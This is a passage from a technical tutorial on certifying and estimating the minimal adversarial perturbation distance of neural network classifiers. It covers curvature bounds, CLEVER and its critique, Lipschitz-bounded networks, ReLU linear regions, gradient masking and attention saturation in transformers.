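Suppose the margin at x is positive, and write m for its value. The margin falls fastest if the move follows the steepest slope and the curvature makes that slope steeper still:

$$m(x+tu)\ge m-gt-\tfrac{1}{2}Mt^2.$$

While the right-hand side is positive, no perturbation of size t can change the decision. Solving for the point where it reaches zero gives a lower bound on the minimal distance:

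$$d(x)\ge\frac{\sqrt{g^2+2Mm}-g}{M}.$$

For an upper bound, we need only one direction that is sure to reach the boundary. In the direction of steepest descent the margin starts to fall at rate g, and curvature can slow this fall by only so much. The margin is therefore at most m − gt + Mt²/2. If 2Mm is at most g², this expression reaches zero, and the margin must have reached zero by then:

$$d(x)\le\frac{g-\sqrt{g^2-2Mm}}{M}.$$

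If 2Mm is larger than g², the parabola turns upwards before it gets to zero, and the argument gives no upper bound.

When there are several rival classes, each has its own m, g and M. The distance d(x) then lies between the smallest of the lower bounds and the smallest of the upper bounds.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves the lower bound for every p-norm. This version measures the gradient in the dual norm, and M limits how much the gradient can change, in that norm, per unit of p-norm distance. For the 2-norm, M is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of the margin's second derivatives) anywhere in the region considered.

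### The curvature ratio

Both bounds are multiples of the first-order estimate r = m/g, and the multiples depend on a single number, the curvature ratio k = Mm/g²:

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+2k}-1}{k}\;\le\;\frac{d(x)}{r(x)}\;\le\;\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2k}}{k}.$$

| k | Minimal distance is at least | Minimal distance is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 r | 1.005 r |
| 0.1 | 0.95 r | 1.06 r |
| 0.25 | 0.90 r | 1.17 r |
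| 0.5 | 0.83 r | 2 r |
| 4 | 0.50 r | no upper bound |
| 100 | 0.13 r | no upper bound |

For small k, the error is about k/2 in either direction. Over the estimated distance m/g, the gradient can change by at most Mm/g, and k is this maximum change divided by the gradient's initial length. In the MNIST example, with a margin of 2.7 and a gradient of length 14, the estimated distance is 0.19. Keeping k at or below 0.1 requires M to be at most about 7.3, so that the gradient changes by at most 1.4 over that distance.

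No formula that uses only m, g and M can improve on these bounds, because some margins reach them. The margin 1 − t − 2t² has m = 1, g = 1 and M = 4, and it reaches zero at the lower bound, t = 0.5. The margin 1 − t + 0.24t² has the same m and g but M = 0.48, and it reaches zero at the upper bound, t = 1.67. The first-order estimate is 1 in both cases. A small increase in curvature can also prevent the margin from reaching zero at all. With 0.26t² instead of 0.24t², k rises from 0.48 to 0.52 and the margin's lowest value is about 0.04.

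Multiplying all logits by a constant doesn't change k, and neither does rescaling every input coordinate by the same factor. A nonlinear transformation of the score does change it. In the earlier logistic example, linearising the probability gives an estimate of 74 when the true distance is 5. There, k is zero for the logit, which is linear, but about 1,070 for the probability, which is large enough to show that the estimate is unreliable. The lower bound computed from the probability is 3.1, which is still correct because it is below the true distance.

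The limit of k = 0.5 also appears in the Newton–Kantorovich theorem, a result on root-finding from the 1940s. Newton's method repeatedly replaces a function with its tangent and moves to the point where the tangent is zero. Along the line of steepest descent, the first-order estimate is the length of the first Newton step. The theorem guarantees convergence if the product of three numbers is at most one half: the length of the first step (m/g), the inverse of the initial slope (1/g) and the limit on how fast the slope changes (M). This product is k, and the theorem places the root within the same upper bound as above. For the margin with 0.24t², the first four steps reach 1, 1.46, 1.63 and 1.67. With 0.26t², they reach 1, 1.54, 1.93 and then −21.

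### Where the curvature bound must hold

The lower bound requires M to hold only within the radius that the bound certifies, and the upper bound requires it only along the line of steepest descent. The upper bound is never more than 2r, so a value of M that holds within 2r of the input is enough for both. If M holds only within a smaller radius R, the lower bound becomes the smaller of R and the formula's result, as in the theorem by Weng and colleagues.

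An M that covers the whole ball can be very pessimistic. For example, the score ‖x‖ − 1 has as its boundary a sphere of radius 1 around the origin. At an input 3 away from the origin, the margin is 2 and the gradient has length 1, so the estimate is 2, which is exactly right. But the curvature rises to 1 between the input and the sphere, so k is 2 and there is no upper bound. All of this curvature is perpendicular to the straight path to the boundary, so it doesn't affect the score along that path.

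For a ReLU network, M does not exist. The gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps where a unit switches on or off, so its rate of change is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the jumps. Computing the Hessian at x therefore gives zero curvature and k = 0, which correctly indicates an exact estimate only if no unit switches before the boundary.

One can also limit the total linearisation error instead of the curvature. *Neural Expansion* (2026) gives a lower bound of this kind for a fixed direction. It subtracts an assumed limit on the error from the margin and divides the rest by the size of the logits' rate of change in that direction. The bound is a certificate only if someone proves the limit. The paper also reports that, in a trained MNIST network, a linear approximation remained good about three times as far in the least sensitive directions as in the most sensitive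 ones. An attack uses the sensitive directions, so an average over all directions would overstate how far the approximation holds for an attack.

### Searching along the initial gradient

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, limit the error of a closely related quantity. They compute the gradient once, at x, and search along the line of steepest descent for the first point where the margin is zero. The distance t(x) to this point cannot be smaller than d(x), because the point is on the boundary. Their theorem limits how much larger it can be. For every angle α between 0 and 45 degrees, there is a distance σ such that all inputs within σ of the boundary satisfy

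$$d(x)\le t(x)\le 2\cos(\alpha)\,d(x).$$

The factor 2cos(α) is between 1.41 and 2.

The proof uses the fact that a smooth boundary is almost flat at small scales. Let p be the boundary point nearest to x. If x is close enough to p, the angle between the gradients at x and p is less than α, and the boundary around p stays between two planes parallel to the tangent plane at p, each at most βd(x) away from it, where β is less than 1. The search line starts at distance d(x) from the tangent plane, so it passes the farther of the two planes after a distance of at most (1 + β)d(x)/cos(α), and must have crossed the boundary by then. Choosing β = cos(2α) makes this bound equal to 2cos(α)d(x).

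A factor near 1.41 allows the gradient to be almost 45 degrees off but requires a nearly flat boundary, while a factor near 2 allows a more uneven boundary but requires a nearly perfect direction. Brau and colleagues find that a factor of about 1.46 gives the largest region for which they can state an explicit size. The region extends from the boundary to a distance of 0.135 times the smallest gradient norm near the boundary, divided by the largest Hessian norm there. Within this distance, the curvature bounds derived above are much tighter and imply that t(x) exceeds d(x) by at most 16%, provided that the limit on the Hessian also holds along the search line.

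The theorem assumes that the margin has derivatives of every order, is positive outside some large ball, and has a nonzero gradient everywhere on the boundary. The second assumption is harmless, because all valid inputs lie in a bounded region and we can change the function outside it. ReLU networks violate the first assumption, because their gradient jumps. Brau and colleagues acknowledge that the first and third assumptions don't hold in general, and suppose that the network is a rounded version of a smooth function that satisfies them.

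Such a smooth function, even if it exists, doesn't help much if its curvature is very large. A common smooth replacement for the ReLU is softplus, ln(1 + eᵃᵗ)/a, which approaches the ReLU as a grows. Its largest error is ln(2)/a and its largest curvature is a/4. Matching the ReLU to within 0.001 requires a = 693, which gives a largest curvature of 173. Since the guaranteed region shrinks in proportion to the curvature, a closer match makes the theorem apply to fewer inputs. In practice, σ is unknown, so Brau and colleagues estimated it from test images.

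With several classes, the search can treat each rival class separately or follow the smallest margin over all of them. Following the smallest margin is faster, but that margin has a kink wherever the runner-up class changes, even if every logit is smooth.

### Certificates from the largest nearby gradient

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, obtain a certificate without using curvature. They replace the gradient at x with the largest gradient in a ball around x. The change in the margin along a straight path is the sum of its rates of change on the way, and by Hölder's inequality none of these rates can exceed the gradient's dual norm at that point. If the path stays within radius R, the total change is at most the length of the path times the largest dual norm within R. Writing m_j for the margin against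 rival j, this gives

$$d(x)\ge\max_{R>0}\,\min\left\{R,\;\min_{j}\frac{m_j(x)}{\max_{\|y-x\|_p\le R}\|\nabla m_j(y)\|_q}\right\}.$$

The gradient's largest dual norm in the ball is the margin's local Lipschitz constant. The result cannot exceed R, because the argument only covers paths that stay inside the ball. A small R therefore limits the certificate, while a large R may include steeper parts of the margin and reduce the fraction. For the margin 1 − t − 2t², whose root is at 0.5, a radius of 0.1 certifies only 0.1, and a radius of 1 certifies 0.2. The best choice is R = 0.39, where the two limits are equal.

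Because the ball contains x, the certificate is never larger than the first-order estimate, and for a linear classifier the two are equal. For a network, the certificate loses accuracy in two ways. First, it applies the steepest slope in the ball to the whole path, although the margin may be that steep only at the end. If we know only that the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, the certificate is smaller than r by a fraction of about k for small k, twice the shortfall of the curvature bound. Second, the ball includes directions that lead away from the boundary. For example, the margin 1 − t + 0.24t² gets flatter towards its root at t = 1.67 but steeper in the opposite direction, so the certificate is only 0.74.

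The maximum is hard to find, but Hein and Andriushchenko derive an upper limit on it for a network with one hidden layer and softplus activations. Within radius R, the input to a hidden unit can change by at most R times the length of the unit's weight vector, which limits the slope of its activation. They combine these limits for each pair of hidden units, using the highest possible slopes where a pair adds to the gradient's length and the lowest where it reduces it. The result may overstate the maximum, which makes the certificate smaller but still valid. The same technique works in principle for more layers, but the amount of computation grows quickly because almost every path through the network has to be treated separately.

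Their local limits were up to eight times smaller than limits that hold for all inputs, so the resulting certificates were up to eight times larger. They also explain why a global limit is a poor choice. An ideal robust classifier has a nearly constant score within each class and changes sharply between classes. These sharp transitions determine its global Lipschitz constant, which then applies even to inputs far from them.

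### CLEVER and the dispute over it

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate the largest gradient in the ball by sampling. This makes their CLEVER score usable for large image classifiers, where proving a good limit is much harder. For each rival class, the computation has four steps:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around x, compute the norm of the margin's gradient at each, and keep the largest.
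2. Repeat this for 500 batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima, and take its upper end point as the estimate of the largest gradient norm.
4. Divide the margin by this estimate, and cap the result at 5.

The third step uses extreme value theory. Under general conditions, the maximum of many independent samples follows one of three distribution types, and only the reverse Weibull type has a finite upper end. A gradient norm with a finite maximum should therefore produce this type, and the fitted end point can exceed every sampled value. Weng and colleagues also extend the underlying theorem to ReLU networks by using one-sided rates of change at the kinks.

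The 500 batches need 512,000 gradients per rival class, compared with one for the first-order estimate. Even so, the samples can miss the points near x that matter for small perturbations. In 784 dimensions, more than 99.9% of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 1% of its radius, so nearly every uniformly drawn point is almost 5 away from x in the 2-norm. For the three ImageNet classifiers in the paper, the strongest attack found perturbations with average 2-norms between 0.19 and 0.84. If the gradient is larger near x than at a distance of 5, the score will be too large. The paper reports that the reverse Weibull distribution fitted the maxima for almost all images, but this test cannot detect larger gradients in areas that no sample reached.

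For some images in the experiments, the score was certainly too high to be a lower bound. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the 2-norm score exceeded the distance of a successful attack for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class. For the two other ImageNet classifiers, this happened for at most 4% of images. Weng and colleagues note that the score exceeded the attack's distance by only a small amount. But the attack's distance is only an upper bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation, so the real excess may be larger, and scores below the attack's distance may also be too high.

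Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample is a vulnerable network with an extra first step that rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels. The rounded image looks the same, and the network remains about as easy to fool. But the rounding function has zero gradient everywhere except at the jumps between levels, where a random sample will almost never land. CLEVER then treats the network as constant and gives it the highest possible score.

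A staircase is not Lipschitz continuous, so the theory behind CLEVER does not cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a narrow, steep ramp. The function then meets the theory's condition, and narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling one arbitrarily small. He adds that ordinary rounding errors can have the same effect, for example when a sigmoid unit saturates and its computed gradient becomes exactly zero. A user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

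Weng and colleagues replied in October 2018 that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation in the softmax, and that it samples many points, so some are likely to fall outside a small flat area around the input. For rounding and similar steps they use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which applies the step on the forward pass but computes the gradient as if the step left its input unchanged. They consider this legitimate because CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their own network works.

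The reply was tested on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.142. It fell to 0.102 when the colours were reduced to 3 bits per channel, and to 0.115 when the images were JPEG-compressed instead. Neither step produced a falsely high score.

The reply works for steps that the user knows about and can bypass, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for. It does not answer the more general objection that a steep region the samples miss still makes the score too high, and that the user cannot detect the error from the output.

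The same paper introduces a second-order CLEVER score, which samples Hessian norms and uses the estimated maximum in the curvature bound. On a small CIFAR-10 network with smooth activations, the second-order score was higher than the original for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up, but for only 24% when the target was random. Both scores were far below the distances an attack found. With runner-up targets, both scores averaged about 0.025, while the attack's distances averaged 0.101.

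### Certificates from proved curvature bounds

To turn the curvature bound into a certificate, we need a proved value of M. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derive one for fully connected networks with smooth activations such as sigmoid, tanh and softplus, but their derivation doesn't work for ReLU. They write the Hessian as a sum with one term for each hidden layer. Each term combines the second derivatives of that layer's activations with the weights and slopes of the other layers. The second derivatives have known bounds, so the weights alone determine bounds on the Hessian that hold for every input.

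Their certificate also uses more information than m and g. It chooses a number η and minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x'-x\|_2^2+\eta\,m(x')$$

over all points x′. On the boundary the second term is zero, so the minimum cannot be larger than half the squared minimal distance. Every η therefore gives a lower bound. Finding the minimum of such an expression is usually hard for a network, but here the curvature limit helps. The squared distance curves upwards at a rate of 1 in every direction. If η is between 0 and 1/M, the second term cannot cancel this, so the expression is convex and gradient descent will find its minimum. The certificate uses the η that gives the largest lower bound. With the same M, it is never smaller than the closed-form lower bound, because it evaluates the network's actual margin around x instead of assuming the worst possible parabola.

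If the minimising point lies on the boundary, it is provably the nearest boundary point, and the certificate equals the minimal distance. Singla and Feizi found that this happened in 44% of cases for an MNIST network with two layers, 23% with three layers and 20% with four. For these inputs, the method computes the exact distance that the first-order estimate approximates, without using a verifier.

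The proved bound M can be far above the network's real curvature, especially in deep networks, and the certificate is then close to zero. Singla and Feizi add the bound to the training loss as a penalty, which greatly reduced it with little or no loss of accuracy. They tested small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so their results don't show that the method works for modern image classifiers.

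### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

We can also bound the slope of the network over all inputs. A linear layer can increase the length of a change in its input by at most a factor of its largest singular value, and ReLU cannot increase it at all. Multiplying the bounds for all layers gives a global Lipschitz constant for the network in the 2-norm.

This product is usually much too large, because the layers rarely all amplify the same change in the input by their maximum factor. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer does the opposite. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the product is 100. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. A certified radius based on the product would be a hundred times too small.

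Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, look for tighter bounds with semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation over matrices. Their method, LipSDP, describes each activation function only by the range of its slope, which is 0 to 1 for ReLU, and finds the smallest Lipschitz constant it can prove using this description. The most accurate version has a variable for every pair of hidden units, about half a million for 1,000 units, and they call it impractical for large networks.

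This version also relies on a mathematical error, the claim that the difference between two units' outputs obeys the same slope limits as the difference between their inputs. Suppose the input of one ReLU rises from 0 to 1 and the input of another rises from −2 to −1. The difference between the inputs stays the same, but the difference between the outputs changes by 1, which the claim rules out. The computed constants may therefore be too small, so they cannot support a certificate, although the paper reports that they almost match the true constants. Versions that treat each unit separately do not have this problem.

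Most work on global Lipschitz constants now builds the limit into the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) reviews ten years of this research. In the most common design, every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too. If the 2-norm measures changes in both the input and the logits, the certified radius is the logit margin divided by √2. This is because a change of length 1 in the logits can lower one and raise another by 0.71 each, which changes their difference by 1.41. A logit margin of 2 therefore certifies a radius of 1.41, with one forward pass and no gradient.

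Brau and colleagues describe this as the guarantee that currently takes the least computation. Even approximate verifiers, which are faster than exact ones, cannot yet run in real time. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. It works with any classifier, but it needs many forward passes and its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid both drawbacks but require special layers and training, so the method can't certify an existing network trained in the usual way. Standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no global Lipschitz constant and need modification before the method applies. The Lipschitz condition works with any measure of distance, including the number of edits to a text.

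A small Lipschitz constant does not have to limit which decisions a network can make. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that for practically any binary classifier, there is a score with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that makes the same decisions. This score is the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) includes a short proof that the signed distance has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If two inputs are on the same side, we can reach the boundary from the first by going through the second, so their distances to the boundary differ by at most the distance between them. If they are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most the line's length.

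Training may not find such a score. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) argued that suitable functions existed, with far better guarantees than any method had achieved, but that the training methods of the time underfitted. Certificates were about as small on the training data as on new data, and larger networks or longer training didn't help much. According to Brau and colleagues, Lipschitz-bounded layers have since become more expressive, and the gap between proved and measured robustness has narrowed.

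### Scores that equal the distance

Even a well-trained 1-Lipschitz network may give certificates smaller than the minimal distance, because its score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance but may change more slowly. If a binary classifier has a score of 0.5 at some input and the score falls by only 0.25 per unit on the way to the boundary, the minimal distance is 2. The certificate is 0.5, which is safe but four times too small. The gradient norm in this example is constant at 0.25, so the first-order estimate gives the correct distance.

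Unitary-gradient networks remove this gap by keeping the norm of the score's gradient at exactly 1. The score then cannot fall faster than 1 per unit of distance, so the boundary is at least m away. Along the path of steepest descent, the score falls by exactly 1 per unit, so the path reaches the boundary after length m. The minimal distance is therefore m, the same value as the score, the certificate and the first-order estimate. Brau and colleagues call classifiers with this property signed distance classifiers.

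The layers of such a network must preserve the length of the gradient as it passes backwards through them. Matrices with perpendicular rows of length 1 do this, as do activation functions that only reorder their inputs or flip signs, such as sorting pairs of values or taking absolute values. ReLU doesn't, because it removes the gradient of every inactive unit. With more than two classes, the gradients of all the differences between logits also need a known, constant length.

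A gradient of length 1 almost everywhere does not guarantee that the score equals the distance to the boundary. The score |t| + 1 has slope 1 or −1 at every point except t = 0, but it never reaches zero. Its value at t = 3 suggests a boundary 4 units away, but following the slope down leads to a minimum after 3 units. The result that Brau and colleagues cite therefore requires the score to be smooth in a region around the boundary, and its guarantee that the score equals the distance holds only near the boundary. Farther away, the score of a unitary-gradient network is still a valid certificate, but it may be smaller than the distance.

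## Why the estimate fails on deep networks and how to test for it

In a deep network, the margin's gradient can change well before the decision boundary, so the first-order estimate may be far too large or too small. ReLU networks are the simplest case because their gradient changes only where a ReLU switches on or off.

### Linear regions

A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions. Within each region the same ReLUs are active, so the network computes a single affine function, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

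One ReLU is enough to make the estimate useless. Suppose an input has a single coordinate t, and its margin is

$$m(t)=1-0.1t-5\max(0,\,t-0.2).$$

At t = 0, the ReLU is off and the margin is 1. The margin falls by 0.1 per unit of t, so the estimate is 10. At t = 0.2, the ReLU switches on and the margin falls by 5.1 per unit, reaching zero at t = 0.39. The estimate is therefore more than 25 times too large.

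A ReLU can also make the estimate too small. The margin 1 − 5t + 4.9 max(0, t − 0.1) initially falls by 5 per unit of t, which gives an estimate of 0.2. But after the ReLU activates at t = 0.1, the margin falls by just 0.1 per unit and reaches zero at t = 5.1.

With more coordinates, the estimate can be wrong even if no ReLU switches on the way to the predicted boundary point, where the linear approximation reaches zero. Take the margin

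$$m(a,b)=1-0.5a-5\max(0,\,b-0.1)$$

at the point (0, 0). The ReLU is off, so only a affects the margin. The predicted boundary point is (2, 0), and the margin there really is zero. But raising b to 0.3 also brings the margin to zero, so the estimate of 2 is almost seven times too large.

The estimate is therefore exact if the predicted boundary point lies in the same region as x and no other region contains a nearer boundary point. If only the first condition holds, the estimate is an upper bound on the minimal distance. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses this fact to prove that a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example just beyond the estimated distance if the region around the input is large enough.

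Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, give a way to check both conditions at once. Each edge of the region is part of a hyperplane where the input to some hidden unit is zero. Writing vᵢ(x) for the input to unit i, the distance from x to the nearest edge is

$$e(x)=\min_i \frac{|v_i(x)|}{\|\nabla v_i(x)\|_q}.$$

This is the first-order estimate's formula, with hidden units in place of the margin. If the estimate is at most e(x), the margin is linear throughout the ball whose radius is the estimate, so the estimate is exact. Otherwise, e(x) is a certified lower bound on the true distance, because the margin is linear up to that distance and doesn't reach zero. In the first example, e(x) is 0.2, about half the true distance of 0.39.

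### How large the regions are

In ordinary networks, the edge of the linear region around an input is usually much closer than the decision boundary. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) reports the distance to the edge for 10,000 MNIST test images in a four-layer network with 98% accuracy. The median was 0.0006 in the 2-norm, less than the smallest possible change to one pixel of an 8-bit image (0.0039). The largest was 0.0091, and no two test images were in the same region.

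Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary MNIST network with one hidden layer, where the decision boundary was much farther away. For at least a third of the test images, they proved that no perturbation with a 2-norm up to 0.3 would cause a mistake. That distance is 500 times the median distance to the edge that Lee and colleagues found, although the two networks were different.

Croce and colleagues also counted the test images for which their check proved the estimate exact in the 2-norm. These are the results for networks with ordinary training:

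| Data | One hidden layer | Ten hidden layers | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.37% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| German traffic signs | 1.12% | 0.14% | 0.00% |

For MNIST, 0.02% is two images out of 10,000.

The regions shrink as networks grow. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, trained fully connected networks of several sizes on MNIST. Throughout training, the average distance from an input to the nearest region edge stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of neurons, which is 0.0004 to 0.0015 for 1,000 neurons. A straight line through input space crossed about as many regions as the network had neurons. They proved that for randomly initialised networks the average number of regions along a line grows linearly with the number of neurons, although in theory the number could grow exponentially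 with depth.

Two networks with the same number of ReLUs may have linear regions of different sizes. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) derives an upper bound on the average density of regions near the data, and this bound is lower when the layers respond to fewer independent directions of change in the input.

The estimate can be accurate even when the regions are small. Switching one ReLU among thousands usually changes the gradient only a little, and the changes from many ReLUs can partly cancel. The error depends on how much the gradient has changed in total by the time the margin reaches zero. The counts in the table therefore show how rarely this check can prove the estimate exact, and the estimate may be close to the true distance for many more images.

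ReLUs that cannot switch on or off within the estimated distance add nothing to the error. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) proved that a significant fraction of the ReLUs in networks trained for robustness could not switch under small perturbations. This fraction fell as the allowed perturbation grew.

### Smooth activations and changes of rival class

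Networks with smooth activations, such as the sigmoid or the GELU common in transformers, have no region edges, and their gradient changes gradually. The curvature ratio limits the resulting error only if the curvature bound holds all the way to the decision boundary.

Measuring the curvature only at x can be badly misleading. Suppose we replace the ReLU in the first example with a softplus that rounds off its corner, ln(1 + e^(100(t − 0.2)))/100. The true distance is still 0.39 and the estimate is still 10. But the sharp bend at t = 0.2 barely affects the derivatives at t = 0. The softplus is almost flat there, so its curvature gives a ratio of about 0.0001, which would normally mean an almost exact estimate.

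The estimate may also select the wrong class as the nearest. Suppose that at distance t from x, the margin against one rival is 1 − t and the margin against another is 3 − t − 5t². The estimated distances at t = 0 are 1 and 3, so the first rival appears nearer. But the second margin falls increasingly fast and reaches zero at t = 0.68, before the first does at t = 1. Taking the minimum over all rivals doesn't prevent this error, because every ratio uses the gradient at x. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* describes an attack that chooses the nearest rival again after every step.

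### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a model's gradients are small or uninformative even though a slight perturbation can flip its decision. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (2024) lists three main causes from earlier work by Athalye and colleagues, and the causes affect the estimate in different ways.

- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** If the gradient is much smaller at x than on the way to the boundary, the estimate is too large. If it is much larger at x, the estimate is too small.
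- **Stochastic gradients.** Some defences add randomness to the network, so each run gives a different gradient. The average squared length of these gradients is the squared length of the average gradient plus the variance of the noise. If the average gradient has length 1 and the noise has variance 3, a typical run gives a gradient of length 2 and an estimate half as large as the average gradient would give.
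- **Shattered gradients.** The gradient is incorrect or changes so sharply that it doesn't describe the overall slope. For example, the margin 1 − t + 0.01 sin(1000t) has ripples of only 0.01 and reaches zero at about t = 1. At t = 0, however, it rises by 9 per unit. The estimate is therefore 0.11, and the predicted boundary point lies in the wrong direction.

Comparing attacks on many inputs can reveal gradient masking. An attack that recalculates the gradient at every step should normally change the classifier's decision on more inputs than one that takes a single step of the same total size. If the single step works better, the gradients are probably misleading.

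*ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* applied this test to vision transformers adapted by prompt tuning, which trains a few extra input vectors and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It concluded that traditional defences had shattered gradients in this setting. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports that training networks to be more linear around their inputs made them less prone to masking.

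### Attention and normalisation in transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Each attention layer computes a score for every pair of tokens, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses them to give each token a weighted average of information from the others. Computing the margin from logits avoids saturation in the output softmax, but the softmaxes in the attention layers can still saturate.

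Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bound how strongly the attention weights respond to small changes in the scores. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights, a small change in the scores changes the weights by at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) times as much, in the 2-norm. On a large vision transformer, this bound exceeded the exact factor by only 3.5% on average.

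The response is strongest, with a factor of 0.5, when two tokens share all the attention equally. It is zero when one token gets all the attention. With weights of 0.999 and 0.001, the factor is about 0.002, 250 times smaller than for an equal split. The response is also weak when attention is spread evenly over many tokens.

A saturated softmax inside the network can cause the same error as one at the output. Suppose the margin is 10p − 5, where p is one of two attention weights, and the difference between their scores falls by 1 per unit of input change. If p starts at 0.999, the margin is 4.99 but its slope is only about 0.01, so the estimate is about 500. But changing the input by only 6.9 makes the two weights equal and the margin zero.

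When the attention weights in a real transformer saturate, the gradient may still look normal in size. The output of an attention layer also depends on the contents of the tokens, and this part of the gradient remains. The gradient then describes the network as if its attention pattern were nearly fixed.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax multiplies a change in the attention scores by at most 0.5 in any p-norm, and reports lower measured values in three sizes of vision transformer. This limit applies only to the step from scores to attention weights. The scores are products of token vectors, so they can change faster as the vectors grow.

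Normalisation layers can flatten the margin too. Root-mean-square normalisation, a common type in transformers, divides a token's features by their typical size. If a token has the features 1 and t, its second feature after normalisation is proportional to

$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{1+t^2}},$$

which levels off as t grows. If the margin is proportional to this value and t starts at 3, the estimate is 30, although the boundary is at t = 0, only 3 away. Batch normalisation, which is common in convolutional networks, doesn't have this effect after training, because it then uses fixed averages and is linear.

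Experiments on vision transformers show that one gradient can be a poor guide even for small perturbations. Yudin and colleagues trained a standard model on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and attacked it with perturbations of up to 2/255 in the infinity-norm. Its accuracy fell from 91.1% to 46.6% after a single gradient step, to 27.5% after a four-step attack, and to 2.1% after AutoAttack. So for at least 44% of the test images, the single step failed although another perturbation within the same limit would have worked. Doubling the size of the single step lowered accuracy only to 39.9%.

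Part of this gap may come from the loss, whose gradient mixes the rival classes. The results also don't compare the first-order estimate with the minimal distance. But the gradient at the starting point was often a poor guide even without the warning sign of gradient masking, since the four-step attack was stronger than the single-step attack.

*Semantic Router* (2025) tested the linear approximation directly in language models that process both images and text. It moved the input in a fixed direction and compared the resulting image features with a first-order prediction. The relative error was 0.16 at a step size of 2 and reached 0.85 for the Qwen model at a step size of 50. The direction of the predicted features was still roughly right, with a similarity of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement.

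These errors are in the features, so they can't be converted directly into errors in the estimated distance to a boundary. They were also measured along the direction of an ordinary image, and the approximation may fail sooner along a direction chosen to flip the classifier's decision.

### Checking the predicted boundary point

The test that needs the least compute is a single forward pass at the predicted boundary point. We should calculate the original class's margin over every other class there and keep the smallest, because the decision may have changed to a different class from the one we expected.

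If this margin is negative, the decision has already changed, so the boundary lies before the predicted point and the estimate is too large. This holds for any network with a continuous margin. A positive margin does not prove that the estimate is too small, because a nearer boundary may lie in another direction, or the margin may have become negative along the way and then positive again.

The three ReLU examples give three different results:

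| Example | Estimate | Minimal distance | Margin at predicted point | Gradient length at x and at predicted point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin falls faster after 0.2 | 10 | 0.39 | −49 | 0.1 and 5.1 |
| Margin falls more slowly after 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 0.49 | 5 and 0.1 |
| Margin falls faster in another direction | 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The test detects the first error. In the second example, it shows that the linear approximation has failed along this line. The third example passes the test, although its estimate is almost seven times too large.

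If the approximation is good, the margin at the predicted point is close to zero, and rounding errors may determine its sign. Moving 1% further makes the test less sensitive to these errors. If the decision has changed there, the minimal distance is at most 1.01 times the estimate.

For a ReLU network, the same forward pass also shows which units have switched on or off between the input and the predicted boundary point. Lee and colleagues prove that if the same units are active at two points, the network is linear everywhere between them, because linear regions are convex. So if no unit has switched, the predicted point lies on the real boundary, or beyond it if the margin against another rival class is already negative. If any unit has switched, the estimate may be wrong, but the switch may also have had little effect.

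### Comparing gradients

A backward pass at the predicted point gives a second gradient to compare with the first. A large difference in length or direction shows that the linear approximation doesn't hold over the estimated distance. Similar gradients are weaker evidence that it does hold, because the gradient could have changed between the two points and changed back. The comparison also doesn't test the approximation in other directions, as the third example shows.

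If the predicted point lies on the boundary, we can use the gradient there to prove that a nearer boundary point exists. In the 2-norm, the line from x to the nearest boundary point must be perpendicular to the boundary, and so parallel to the gradient at that point. If the two directions differ at the predicted point, we can move along the boundary to a point closer to x. If the angle between them is 60 degrees, for example, the plane tangent to the boundary at the predicted point is half as far from x as the point itself. In the infinity-norm, every coordinate with a nonzero gradient at the nearest boundary point must have moved by the full size of the perturbation, in the direction that lowers the margin.

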